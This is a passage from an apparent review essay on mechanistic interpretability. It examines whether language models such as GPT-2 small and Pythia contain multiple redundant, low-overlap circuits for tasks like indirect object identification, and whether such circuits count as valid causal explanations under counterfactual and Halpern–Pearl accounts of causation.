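|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Circuits A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%. This is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The overlap is still far below the 18.5% between two circuits found without the penalty, using only different random starts.

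The penalty doesn't always push the overlap this low. In a longer series of penalised searches on the same task, the first two circuits shared 213 of 1,654 edges, or 12.9%.

A and B overlap much more when we count components instead of edges. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and the overlap between the two sets is 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. The circuits therefore use many of the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this graph, partly because each head has separate edges into its query, key and value. Many of these edges can carry similar information, such as which names occur in the prompt, so a search can choose different edges to give the same head that information.

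### Removing either circuit disables the other

Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, their circuits are already active in the intact model and each supports the task independently. But the complement scores don't fit well with full independence.

Removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. By the earlier argument about disjoint circuits, this couldn't happen if those 1,193 edges were sufficient and adding edges never hurt. So either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or other edges left in the model interfere with B's remaining edges, or both. The same reasoning applies to A when B is removed.

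Running B alone without the 96 shared edges would help separate these explanations. If B failed, it would need the shared edges. If B still gave the right answers, the larger model's failure would have to be due to interference. In a closely related experiment on 20 other IOI circuits, Chen and colleagues found that removing just three edges common to all of them lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, so shared edges matter a great deal there. A and B are each larger than any of those 20 circuits, so they seem to come from separate searches, and the same three edges may not explain their scores.

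The completeness term works against the overlap penalty, which makes some sharing likely from the start. DiscoGP looks for circuits that are both sufficient and breaking sets. In a network where extra edges never hurt, it could therefore reduce the overlap to one edge but not to zero. To find fully separate circuits, a search would have to allow a circuit whose removal leaves the behaviour intact.

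### Twenty searches for each task

Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each of several tasks. These included IOI, choosing between "herself" and "himself" after "Margaret is describing", choosing between "eyes" and "eye" after "This woman sees these", and naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. The table shows the overlap between one selected pair of circuits per task, then results from the 20 penalised searches.

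| Task | Overlap of selected pair | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in any circuit | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4.1% | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| Gender agreement | 6.2% | 15 | 5,791 | 94.4% |
| Number agreement ("herself" or "themselves") | 5.3% | 10 | 4,890 | 95.0% |
| Determiner and noun | 5.8% | 17 | 3,440 | 95.1% |
| Python documentation | 11.0% | 18 | 7,314 | 99.0% |

Without the penalty, the 20 IOI circuits all shared 20 of 6,560 edges. Different random starts alone can therefore produce circuits with few edges common to all, and the penalty reduces the number further. In Pythia 160M, 20 IOI circuits found with the penalty also had few edges in common (39 of 11,470), although their mean accuracy was only 80%.

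The IOI ratio of 11 to 7,382, or 0.15%, depends on the number of searches, so it should not be read as a lower overlap than 4.1%. Each new circuit can only shrink the set of edges common to all circuits and grow the set found in at least one, or leave either unchanged. The ratio therefore falls as the number of searches rises, even if each pair of circuits overlaps as much as before.

Random circuits are a more informative comparison. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did. The 11 edges found in all 20 searches, despite the penalty for reusing them, are therefore strong evidence of a small common core. Chen and colleagues found that these 11 edges alone score over 90% on IOI.

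The other 900 or so edges in each circuit improve accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these edges may be noise. Overlap gives every edge equal weight, so two circuits can have a very low overlap even if a few shared edges account for most of their accuracy. A fairer test of whether the circuits differ would prune each one until removing any remaining edge would lower accuracy, and then compare what remained.

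### Other search methods

ACDC, like DiscoGP, can return different circuits for the same behaviour. It tests edges one at a time, so it has to visit the heads within a layer in some order, even though the model computes them in parallel. Chen and colleagues changed only this order and obtained different IOI circuits. The measured overlap depended heavily on the type of ablation. The circuits shared 174 of 608 edges (29%) with resampling ablation and 302 of 6,951 (4%) with zero ablation.

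Overlap also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges at once. When its circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, rather than only choose the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits rose from 0.064 to 0.340. On the Python task, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

Chen and colleagues attribute the higher overlap to edges that help preserve the whole distribution but aren't specific to the task. That is possible, but a circuit can also choose correctly between two names in many ways, including some that would produce poor predictions for everything else. Requiring it to match the full distribution excludes some of these ways. Even so, two equally large circuits with an overlap of 0.340 share only about half of their edges.

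### The three-edge core

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still did well on IOI. They found three edges that form a single path. The first carries the token embeddings into the MLP of layer 0, the second carries that MLP's output into the value input of head 10.7, and the third carries the head's output to the logits. With everything else set to zero, the model picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

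Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because it is one of the negative name movers. A circuit made of this head alone should give "John" the higher logit.

Zero ablation offers a likely explanation. The three-edge circuit leaves out every edge into the head's query and key, so both are the same at every position. All attention scores are then equal, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, of which one is "Mary" and two are "John". If the head lowers the logit of a fully attended name by $s$, the logit difference is

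$$-\frac{s}{14} - \left(-\frac{2s}{14}\right) = \frac{s}{14}$$

The difference is positive, so the circuit predicts "Mary". In effect, it counts the names and suppresses the one that occurs more often. It would make an error whenever the head suppresses the right name more than twice as strongly as the wrong one, which could explain why the score is below 100%. This account is an inference from how the edges connect, and measuring the head's attention inside the small circuit would test it. If it is right, the circuit's method depends on the ablation, because the intact head attends selectively and suppresses the right answer.

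### Removing the core edges one at a time and in pairs

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that the model can do without any one of the three edges. The table supports this, but also shows that the model fails when any two are removed. Removing edges one at a time would have made all three look unimportant.

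These results don't show that the edges back each other up, because accuracy depends only on which name ranks first. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits and each edge removed lowers the lead by 2. After one removal the lead is 1 and accuracy is unchanged, but after two it is −1 and the model chooses the wrong name. Each edge contributes separately, as in an ADDER gate, yet accuracy changes as it would if the edges were redundant. Measuring the logit difference would distinguish separate contributions from redundancy.

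The pattern is also odd for three edges on one path. After the third edge is removed, head 10.7 can no longer affect the logits directly. Removing the second edge as well changes only what the head sends to the few components after it, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. Earlier work on this head does not predict such a large effect by that route, so the result needs an independent replication. The model now chooses the wrong name on more than two thirds of the prompts, which means it still distinguishes the names but usually prefers the wrong one.

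Removing two particular edges is enough to make the model fail, so a circuit that contains the core can pass the complement test whether or not its other 900 edges matter. The low complement scores of the 20 IOI circuits are therefore weak evidence of how complete those circuits are.

When the researchers prohibited all three edges, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%, which suggests that this search depends on a core. But Chen and colleagues argue that the core isn't essential, because the search succeeded without it when they split IOI into two tasks by the order of the names. The correct name always comes first in one task, as in "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", and second in the other.

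Splitting the task makes it much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can score 100% by choosing the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. The circuits that avoid the core may do this, in which case they are circuits for a different behaviour. Testing each circuit on prompts with the opposite order would show whether it does, because a circuit that relies on position would choose the wrong name nearly every time.

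### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. They treat the output of each head and MLP as one removable term and ignore normalization. They assume that keeping or removing terms affects the logits almost linearly, so that a circuit's effect is close to a sum of fixed contributions. They also assume that the full model's highest-scoring token leads every other token by at least some margin $\gamma$. A circuit whose logits all differ from the full model's by less than $\gamma/2$ then has the same highest-scoring token, and therefore the same accuracy.

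The theorem itself takes for granted two low-overlap sets of terms with nearly equal effects. A counting argument is meant to show that such sets exist. Take every circuit with $s$ terms and round its logits to a grid with spacing $\delta$. If there are more circuits than grid cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell and therefore produce nearly the same logits. With enough circuits in one cell, two of them must also have a low overlap. The number of cells is at most

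$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where $B$ is the largest change that one term can make to a logit and $D$ is the number of logits across all prompts.

Counting can show that some different circuits behave alike, but not that they match the full model. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could give the same wrong answers. The proof establishes that the circuits are faithful only because it assumes that a pruned circuit's logits stay close to those of the full model.

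The counting condition also fails for GPT-2 small. The proof uses 13 terms in each of 12 layers, or 156 in total, so there are at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. $K$ is at least $2^D$, which exceeds that number once $D$ passes 152. A single prompt already has 50,257 logits, one per vocabulary token. Even if we kept only one number per prompt, such as the logit difference, the argument would cover at most 152 prompts. Low-overlap circuits can still exist when the condition fails, but the evidence for them then has to come from experiments.

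The clearest experimental evidence comes from networks small enough to search completely. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed the possible explanations of small MLPs trained on logical functions and found many different circuits with no errors. The number of these circuits increased quickly with network size.

### Different edges, one copying mechanism

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges do different things. They used a copying task in which each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in The Pile and added a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency. Using ACDC with resampling ablation, they extracted 75 circuits, three per condition in each of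 five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Searches using rare and common words produced different circuits, but so did repeated searches within one word-frequency band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used for the others.

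To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges found for only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If the edges found only for rare words performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. The last column below gives the average gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on the condition the edges came from.

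| Pythia model | Overlap between conditions | Circuit accuracy retained by edges in all five | Gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In the largest model, adding one condition's edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on that condition and by 0.73 on the others, compared with 0.01 for the same number of random edges. Although the circuits look more different in larger models, the edges that distinguish them are almost equally useful for every condition.

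The edges common to all five conditions (the strict core) do poorly by themselves in the largest model. Makou and colleagues also tested a looser core, made up of every edge found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the looser core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The estimate excludes the smallest model because it often failed the task even when intact.

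The shared edges also fit a known mechanism. Previous token heads and induction heads appeared in the strict core more often than expected by chance. In a further test, the researchers inserted the residual stream from a prompt in one band into the final position of a prompt from another. At the best layer, every model except the smallest then produced the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Swapping between bands worked about as well as swapping within one.

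### Could the method have detected two mechanisms?

High transfer would mean little if these tests always produced it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt. The other was to look up the final token's partner in a memorized table, ignoring the tokens between the first and the last.

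Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, direct ablation showed that copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer and that the memorized table depended on the MLPs there. The researchers ran their circuit search only on these six.

This time the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and on average slightly worsened performance. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they differ this much. The test is weaker evidence that it can detect subtle differences, because copying and table lookup use almost entirely different parts of these small models.

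Makou and colleagues repeated the core tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a nearby noun of the opposite number. Edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. The strict core again did much worse. The researchers didn't repeat the activation swaps, so the evidence for a single mechanism is narrower on this task.

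Makou and colleagues' results do not show why so many edges are interchangeable. The search may be choosing among several small circuits that all satisfy its criteria, or the model may run redundant routes at the same time. They note that only ablating several circuits together could provide specific evidence of redundant routes.

### Why the studies disagree about a common core

The disagreement comes partly from the definition of a core. Chen and colleagues stress how few edges appear in all 20 circuits, while Makou and colleagues rely mainly on edges that appear in most conditions. If one search replaces an edge with another, the original edge drops out of the first kind of core but can remain in the second. For example, if five edges can each fill the same role and every search picks one at random, none of them is likely to appear in all 20 circuits, even though every circuit contains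 one of the five.

The searches also had different goals. The search with an overlap penalty was meant to find the most different circuits that still work, whereas repeating ACDC on new words shows how much circuits vary without that penalty. The same model can produce both results, because low overlap under the penalty shows that an alternative circuit is possible, while higher overlap across ACDC runs shows which edges the search usually selects.

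Differences in ablation and scoring widen the gap further. Chen and colleagues used zero ablation in their main experiments and scored circuits only on whether one answer outranked another. Makou and colleagues used resampling, and their version of ACDC kept edges that helped to match the model's full output distribution. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, both choices affected overlap. ACDC circuits overlapped more with resampling than with zero ablation, and matching the full distribution raised the lowest overlap for EdgePruning to 0.340. That is close to the average overlap of 0.366 between conditions in Pythia 1.4B, though the models and tasks differ.

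The two studies agree more closely on the central fact than their titles suggest. The 11 edges common to every penalised IOI circuit score over 90% alone, and removing three of them from the circuits lowers the circuits' accuracy to near chance. These 11 edges appear to form a shared core, at least for IOI with both name orders and under zero ablation. It is still disputed whether the edges outside the core represent alternative mechanisms or different ways of supplying the same mechanism.

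Researchers could apply each study's test to the other's circuits, either by measuring how well the edges shared by most of the unpenalised IOI circuits perform on their own, or by running the overlap penalty on the copying task. If the penalised copying circuits still shared a set of edges that recovered nearly all their accuracy, the case for one mechanism would be much stronger.

### Disjoint groups of neurons that change an answer

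Yavuz's single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternatives on a much smaller scale. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step is to identify Simba, and the second is to identify his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on the 10 or 11 that each model could answer reliably.

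For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a simpler question about the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model gave the first token of "Simba" a higher logit than that of "Scar". Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

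Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that flipped an answer contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group could flip in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

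Such subsets were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and treats the finding as exploratory.

This pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose replacing each of six neurons reduces the lead of "Scar" by 1.1 logits. If the lead is 3, replacing any three flips the answer, so two separate groups of three both succeed. If the lead is 6, all six must be replaced, so there cannot be two separate groups. The measured effects were close to additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

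Here, disturbing either of the disjoint groups was enough to change the answer, which doesn't show that either group can produce the answer on its own. If the groups were true backups for each other, disturbing only one would leave the answer unchanged, because the other would still support it. In the terms used earlier for ablations, these groups are more like breaking sets than sufficient sets. Even a single chain of two components has two disjoint breaking sets, since disturbing either component breaks the chain.

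The comparison is inexact because the replacement activations also supply new information. Replacing the full group typically raised the first-step answer's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's logit by 3.7, so the subsets can be seen as alternative ways to insert "Simba" into the computation. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the right answer's lead substantially, so part of the effect is general disruption.

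Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from logits and didn't check what text the model generated with them. The search also covered only 12 preselected neurons and one token position, so it may have missed other subsets. The results are good evidence that more than one group of neurons can change the answer, but only indirect evidence about how many circuits normally produce it.

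## Whether redundant circuits are equally correct explanations

Two circuits can each produce the right answer alone but contribute very differently when the whole model runs. Whether both are correct explanations depends partly on how they are related in the whole model. Writers on causation distinguish three such relations.

### Preemption, overdetermination and addition

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example of preemption. One person stabs Jim and another poisons him. If the stabbing kills him before the poison takes effect, it preempts the poisoning. A dormant backup component is like the poison because it would produce the effect if the main component did not.

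*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes cases in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob. If each gives him a lethal dose and both doses act, his death is overdetermined, because either dose would have been enough. The counterpart in a circuit is an OR gate whose inputs are all active, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

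If Jane and Julie each give half a lethal dose, the two doses together kill, but neither would alone. Yavuz found neurons in Qwen3 0.6B whose effects add up in a nearly pure way, using questions that offer two cities as possible answers. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons together reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Adding the single-neuron effects predicted the effects of ablating subsets almost perfectly, and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. Even so, on 8 of the 10 questions, separate subsets each produced a large share of the effect, because the total can be divided among the neurons in many ways.

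The table compares the three relations using invented numbers for two components, with an intact margin of 2. In the middle column, each component supplies 2, but a later step caps the total at 2.

| | Dormant backup | Two sufficient pathways | Contributions that add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact outputs | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Margin without the first | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Margin without the second | 2 | 2 | 1 |
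| Margin without both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin without the first, second held at its intact output | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary removals distinguish addition from the other two relations, but they can't distinguish a dormant backup from a second active pathway. Holding the second component fixed separates those two cases.

### Lewis's counterfactual account

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis formalised the simple counterfactual theory described earlier. Ablating a component tests whether the answer counterfactually depends on it. Jim's death doesn't depend on the stabbing, because the poison would have killed him anyway, and Bob's death doesn't depend on either of the two lethal doses. By the same test, neither a primary head with a perfect backup nor a single input of an OR gate is a cause of the answer.

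Lewis recognised that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and he extended his account to include chains of dependent steps. Such chains can show that the primary head is a cause even when it has a dormant backup. If we cut only the edge from the primary head to the logits, the backup still receives the primary's signal, so it stays dormant and the model no longer produces the answer. The answer therefore depends on what that edge carries, which in turn depends on the primary. With two active pathways, however, the answer survives the loss of either edge, so chains don't show that either pathway is a cause.

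Treating every chain of dependence as causal also counts some things as causes that aren't. In an example that Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because he ducks, and he ducks because of the boulder, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused him to survive. An ablation that triggers a backup has the same structure. The backup's response depends on the ablation, and the right answer depends on that response, but deleting the primary head didn't cause the model to be right.

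### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, as Dyrkolbotn states it, a set of variables $X$ is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The outcome occurred.
2. For some set $W$ of other variables, changing $X$ while $W$ keeps its actual values prevents the outcome.
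3. No smaller part of $X$ satisfies the first two conditions.

The second condition solves the problem with preemption. Let $P$ be 1 when the primary head supplies the answer, let $B$ be the backup's response, and let $A$ be 1 when the model is right:

$$B = 1 - P, \qquad A = \max(P, B)$$

In the intact run, $P = 1$, $B = 0$ and $A = 1$. Setting $P$ to 0 raises $B$ to 1, so the answer stays right and does not depend on $P$ under Lewis's simple test. If we also hold $B$ at its actual value of 0, the answer becomes wrong, so the primary is a cause. The backup is not a cause, because changing $B$ from 0 to 1 leaves the answer right.

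Two active pathways need a different solution. If $A = \max(P_1, P_2)$ and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves $A$ at 1, but setting both to 0 changes $A$ to 0. The two inputs together are therefore a cause, and each is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition let us hold $P_2$ at 0, so $P_1$ could be a cause by itself. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that the 2015 version lets us hold variables only at their actual values.

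Interpretability researchers already run experiments of this kind. When they freeze the backups while ablating the primary component, they apply the second condition with the backups as $W$. Measuring a direct effect applies the same condition with every other component in $W$.

The definition also shares a weakness with direct effects. Suppose one component adds 3 to the margin, a later component reacts by subtracting 3, and the rest of the model supplies 1. The margin is 1 with or without the first component. But if we hold the second at −3 and delete the first, the margin falls to −2 and the model gets the answer wrong. The first component therefore counts as a cause, even though the model does just as well without it and has no backup for it.

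Dyrkolbotn's own objection uses a mixed case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Bob would have lived without Julie's dose, so under the 2015 definition only Julie's dose is a cause. But if Julie could have given half a lethal dose and no less, the result changes. Halving her dose wouldn't have saved Bob, and neither would removing Jane's, but doing both would. Jane's dose is now part of the cause, although the actual events are the same. Dyrkolbotn concludes that it may be better to think of causes as contributions to an outcome.

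The choice of ablation similarly affects circuits, because it determines which alternative values a component can take. In Yavuz's experiment, replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the answer's lead, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The neurons matter if zero is an allowed alternative, but they don't explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.

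### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller argues that ablation studies miss causes because most of them test one component at a time to see whether the output depends on it. Components that duplicate each other's effects fail this test, and neural networks contain a lot of duplication, since researchers can often remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without much loss of performance. Mueller concludes that ablation studies find fewer of the relevant components than researchers expect, and that we don't know how many are missing or what kinds they are.

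The omissions may also be systematic. Mueller suggests that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Ablation would then miss those kinds more often, so the components that a study finds would not be a representative sample.

Components that seem redundant on one dataset may function differently on another. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, removing either neuron might have little effect. Testing on more varied questions could show that the two do different things.

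One objection is that effects in a neural network come in degrees, so a duplicated component should still have a small effect. Mueller replies that this effect can be tiny when the receiving component is close to its maximum output. Researchers then usually apply a cut-off, which removes components with tiny effects from the circuit.

The third premise is the least secure. Pruning shows that a model has spare capacity, but not that two components can each produce the same effect on their own. The argument is therefore strongest where researchers have documented redundancy, as with the backup name movers and the OR gates in GPT-2 small.

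Ablation studies can also miss components that act only through others. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M included a feature that promotes the next number but nothing that feeds into it, so the circuit didn't show how the model computes that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the final prediction. The new circuit included early features that detect particular numbers, later ones that detect sequences of numbers, and others that detect increasing sequences.

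### Is every sufficient circuit a valid explanation?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues take the most permissive position. They reject the assumption that a unique or nearly unique mechanism implements each function, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They argue that a circuit explains a task if it is faithful, small, and necessary for the rest of the model to do the task. Several circuits with little overlap meet this standard equally well, so each is one of many valid realisations.

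If these circuits, unlike backups, are already active in normal operation, as claimed, then they are explanations of the intact model. But the main evidence is that each circuit works in isolation, which can't show that it is active in normal operation.

Chen and colleagues run a circuit alone by setting every edge outside it to zero, which is also how an experimenter would activate a dormant backup. In the two-component example, the backup produces the full margin once the primary is removed, so it passes the sufficiency test despite contributing nothing in the intact model. The test therefore shows what a circuit can do without the rest of the model, but not whether the model normally uses it.

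A transformer computes every head on every prompt, so an edge can carry a signal in a normal run without affecting the answer. Showing that a circuit's edges carry signals therefore doesn't help establish that the circuit explains the answer.

Under the NESS test from legal theory, which Dyrkolbotn also discusses, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. A circuit with no unnecessary components looks like such a set, but it may not meet the requirement that the conditions actually held, because a component may behave differently when the circuit runs alone, as head 10.7 probably does in the three-edge IOI circuit. Researchers could check this by comparing what each edge carries in the full model with what it carries when the circuit runs alone. Close agreement would be good evidence that the circuit's computation also takes place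 in the intact model.

The mathematical argument in the same paper assumes that the effects of a circuit's parts nearly add up. If so, any subset of parts whose effects have a large enough sum gives the right answer. This suggests that the circuits may be active without being independent. Suppose a motion needs five votes and receives ten. Any five of the supporters would have been enough, and there are 252 such groups, but they are not 252 separate explanations of why the motion passed, because all ten votes contributed to the result.

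Chen and colleagues conclude that behaviour comes from a dense set of "competing, partially redundant mechanisms", so they could reply that they don't present any one circuit as the mechanism. But if the whole set produces the behaviour, each circuit describes only part of it.

### Does only the pathway in use count?

A stricter position, based on work on actual causation, holds that explaining an outcome means identifying its causes, and that a preempted pathway is not a cause. A backup component that stayed dormant is therefore not part of the explanation, just as poison does not explain a person's death if something else killed them before it took effect.

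This position gives a clear answer for dormant backups, but it can't be used to choose between two active pathways, because the model used both. It also applies to single runs, whereas researchers usually propose a circuit to explain a behaviour across many prompts. A head that is dormant on one prompt may contribute most to the behaviour on another. Rushing and Nanda, for example, saw backup name movers copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated.

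A defender could accept a separate explanation for each prompt and group the explanations that resemble each other. Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues (2026) that did something similar for IOI. The circuits they traced for individual prompts formed families that corresponded to differences in the prompt templates. This approach keeps the explanations close to what the model did, but it leaves several explanations for one task.

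### Is the explanation the whole structure?

We might instead judge an explanation by what it predicts. If pathway A is the whole explanation, the behaviour should fail when we remove A. If the behaviour survives because of pathway B, then A is only part of the explanation, and the full one is "A or B". Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion rests on this reasoning. Mueller likewise argues that an accurate and complete account of a behaviour must include its redundant causes.

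"A or B" can describe two different structures. In one, both components are active in the intact model. The other has a dormant backup and is better described as "A, and B if A is missing". As the earlier table shows, removing A, B or both has the same effect in each structure. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure B's output in the intact model, or hold that output fixed while removing A.

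The other difficulty is that an explanation that includes every alternative circuit could become nearly as complicated as the model. The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the overlap penalty each contain about 3% of the model's edges, but together they contain about 23%. The combined set grew as the researchers added circuits.

Mueller acknowledges this trade-off and recommends prioritising information that allows a shorter description of how the model produces the behaviour. For example, "Any of these five heads can copy the name" is short, even if a list of all their edges is long. The whole structure is therefore a practical explanation only if researchers can summarise what its alternatives have in common.

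### Are the circuits really rivals?

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges may implement a single mechanism rather than alternative ones. In their transfer tests and activation swaps, such circuits appeared to perform the same computation, and they call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". On this view, a search returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

The number of mechanisms we see also depends on how finely we describe the circuit, because two circuits can have different edges but similar sets of heads. Makou and colleagues ran the edges common to all their conditions alone, and also with every other outgoing edge of the components where they start. Including the other edges raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, so the common edges alone missed a lot that was available through the same components' other connections.

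The best reply is that models can give the same answers through different computations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested this on models with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

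The method creates variants of a model by changing components outside its circuit. It then checks whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the two models and near 0 if it always can. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

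On IOI, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies also found different IOI circuits in the two families. These results compare whole models, so they don't show whether two circuits inside one model use the same algorithm.

Applying the method to redundant circuits would raise another problem, because the method assumes that changing components outside the circuit leaves the algorithm the same. If one of those components is a dormant backup, the method is therefore assuming that the backup isn't part of the mechanism.

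Makou and colleagues swapped activations, which gives stronger evidence than matching answers, but they didn't test for differences between features inside a component. They note that a name mover in Franco and colleagues' study could carry entirely different signals on different prompt templates while keeping its general role. This is one mechanism if we describe the role, but several if we describe the signals.

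### Identical copies and different structures

Makou and colleagues compare interchangeable circuits to degeneracy in biology, a term Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used in 2001 for structurally different elements that perform the same function. Redundancy, in the narrow biological sense, means having identical copies, such as a spare copy of a gene. A different gene that can serve the same function is an example of degeneracy.

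The distinction affects whether two circuits are equally correct explanations. Identical copies that receive the same input always produce the same output, so describing how one works also describes how the other works. Wang and colleagues imagined two identical sub-circuits of this kind. An account of only one would omit the fact that the model has two, but it would describe the computation correctly.

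Structurally different circuits may agree only on the inputs that researchers have tested. Suppose one IOI circuit suppresses the name that occurs more often, while another suppresses the name at a particular position. Both could answer every standard prompt correctly. They could give different answers on prompts that repeat both names or change their order, and comparing them with the full model would show which one predicts its behaviour better. Two circuits can therefore summarize the model's answers on one dataset equally well, even if one is a better explanation of how the model works.

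The backup name movers are closer to an example of degeneracy, in which different components can do the same job, than to a set of duplicates, since only half of them work much as the name movers do in the intact model.

### The IOI backups under three questions

The backup name movers are a hard case for all these positions, because they contribute a little in the intact model and much more after a knockout. How we should treat them depends on what we want to explain.

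An explanation of why the intact model preferred "Mary" in an actual run should list the name movers as the main contributors and the backups as minor ones. Gong and colleagues measured a direct contribution of 2.52 logits from the name movers and 0.57 from the backups. Leaving the backups out is a reasonable simplification, but it isn't exact.

A yes-or-no test of causation is unreliable here. If every other component stayed fixed, subtracting the name movers' contribution would reduce the average logit difference from 2.57 to about 0.05, which still slightly favours "Mary". Subtracting the backups' contribution as well would lower it to −0.52. On these averages, the model would answer wrongly only if both groups were removed, so the backups would be part of the cause. But 0.05 is smaller than the variation between samples of prompts, so in another sample the name movers might count as a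 cause by themselves. Dyrkolbotn's idea of causal contribution suits this case better than a strict division into causes and non-causes.

An explanation of how the model behaves under damage should include the backups, because without them it would wrongly predict a large drop in performance when the name movers are removed. An explanation that includes only the name movers and the backups is still too simple, because the model keeps half of its logit difference with both groups removed. The two groups are also alternative endings to one circuit, not two complete circuits. Running a circuit in isolation is also a form of damage, since it removes almost everything else in the model. The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are therefore better evidence about what can survive severe damage than about what happens in a normal run.

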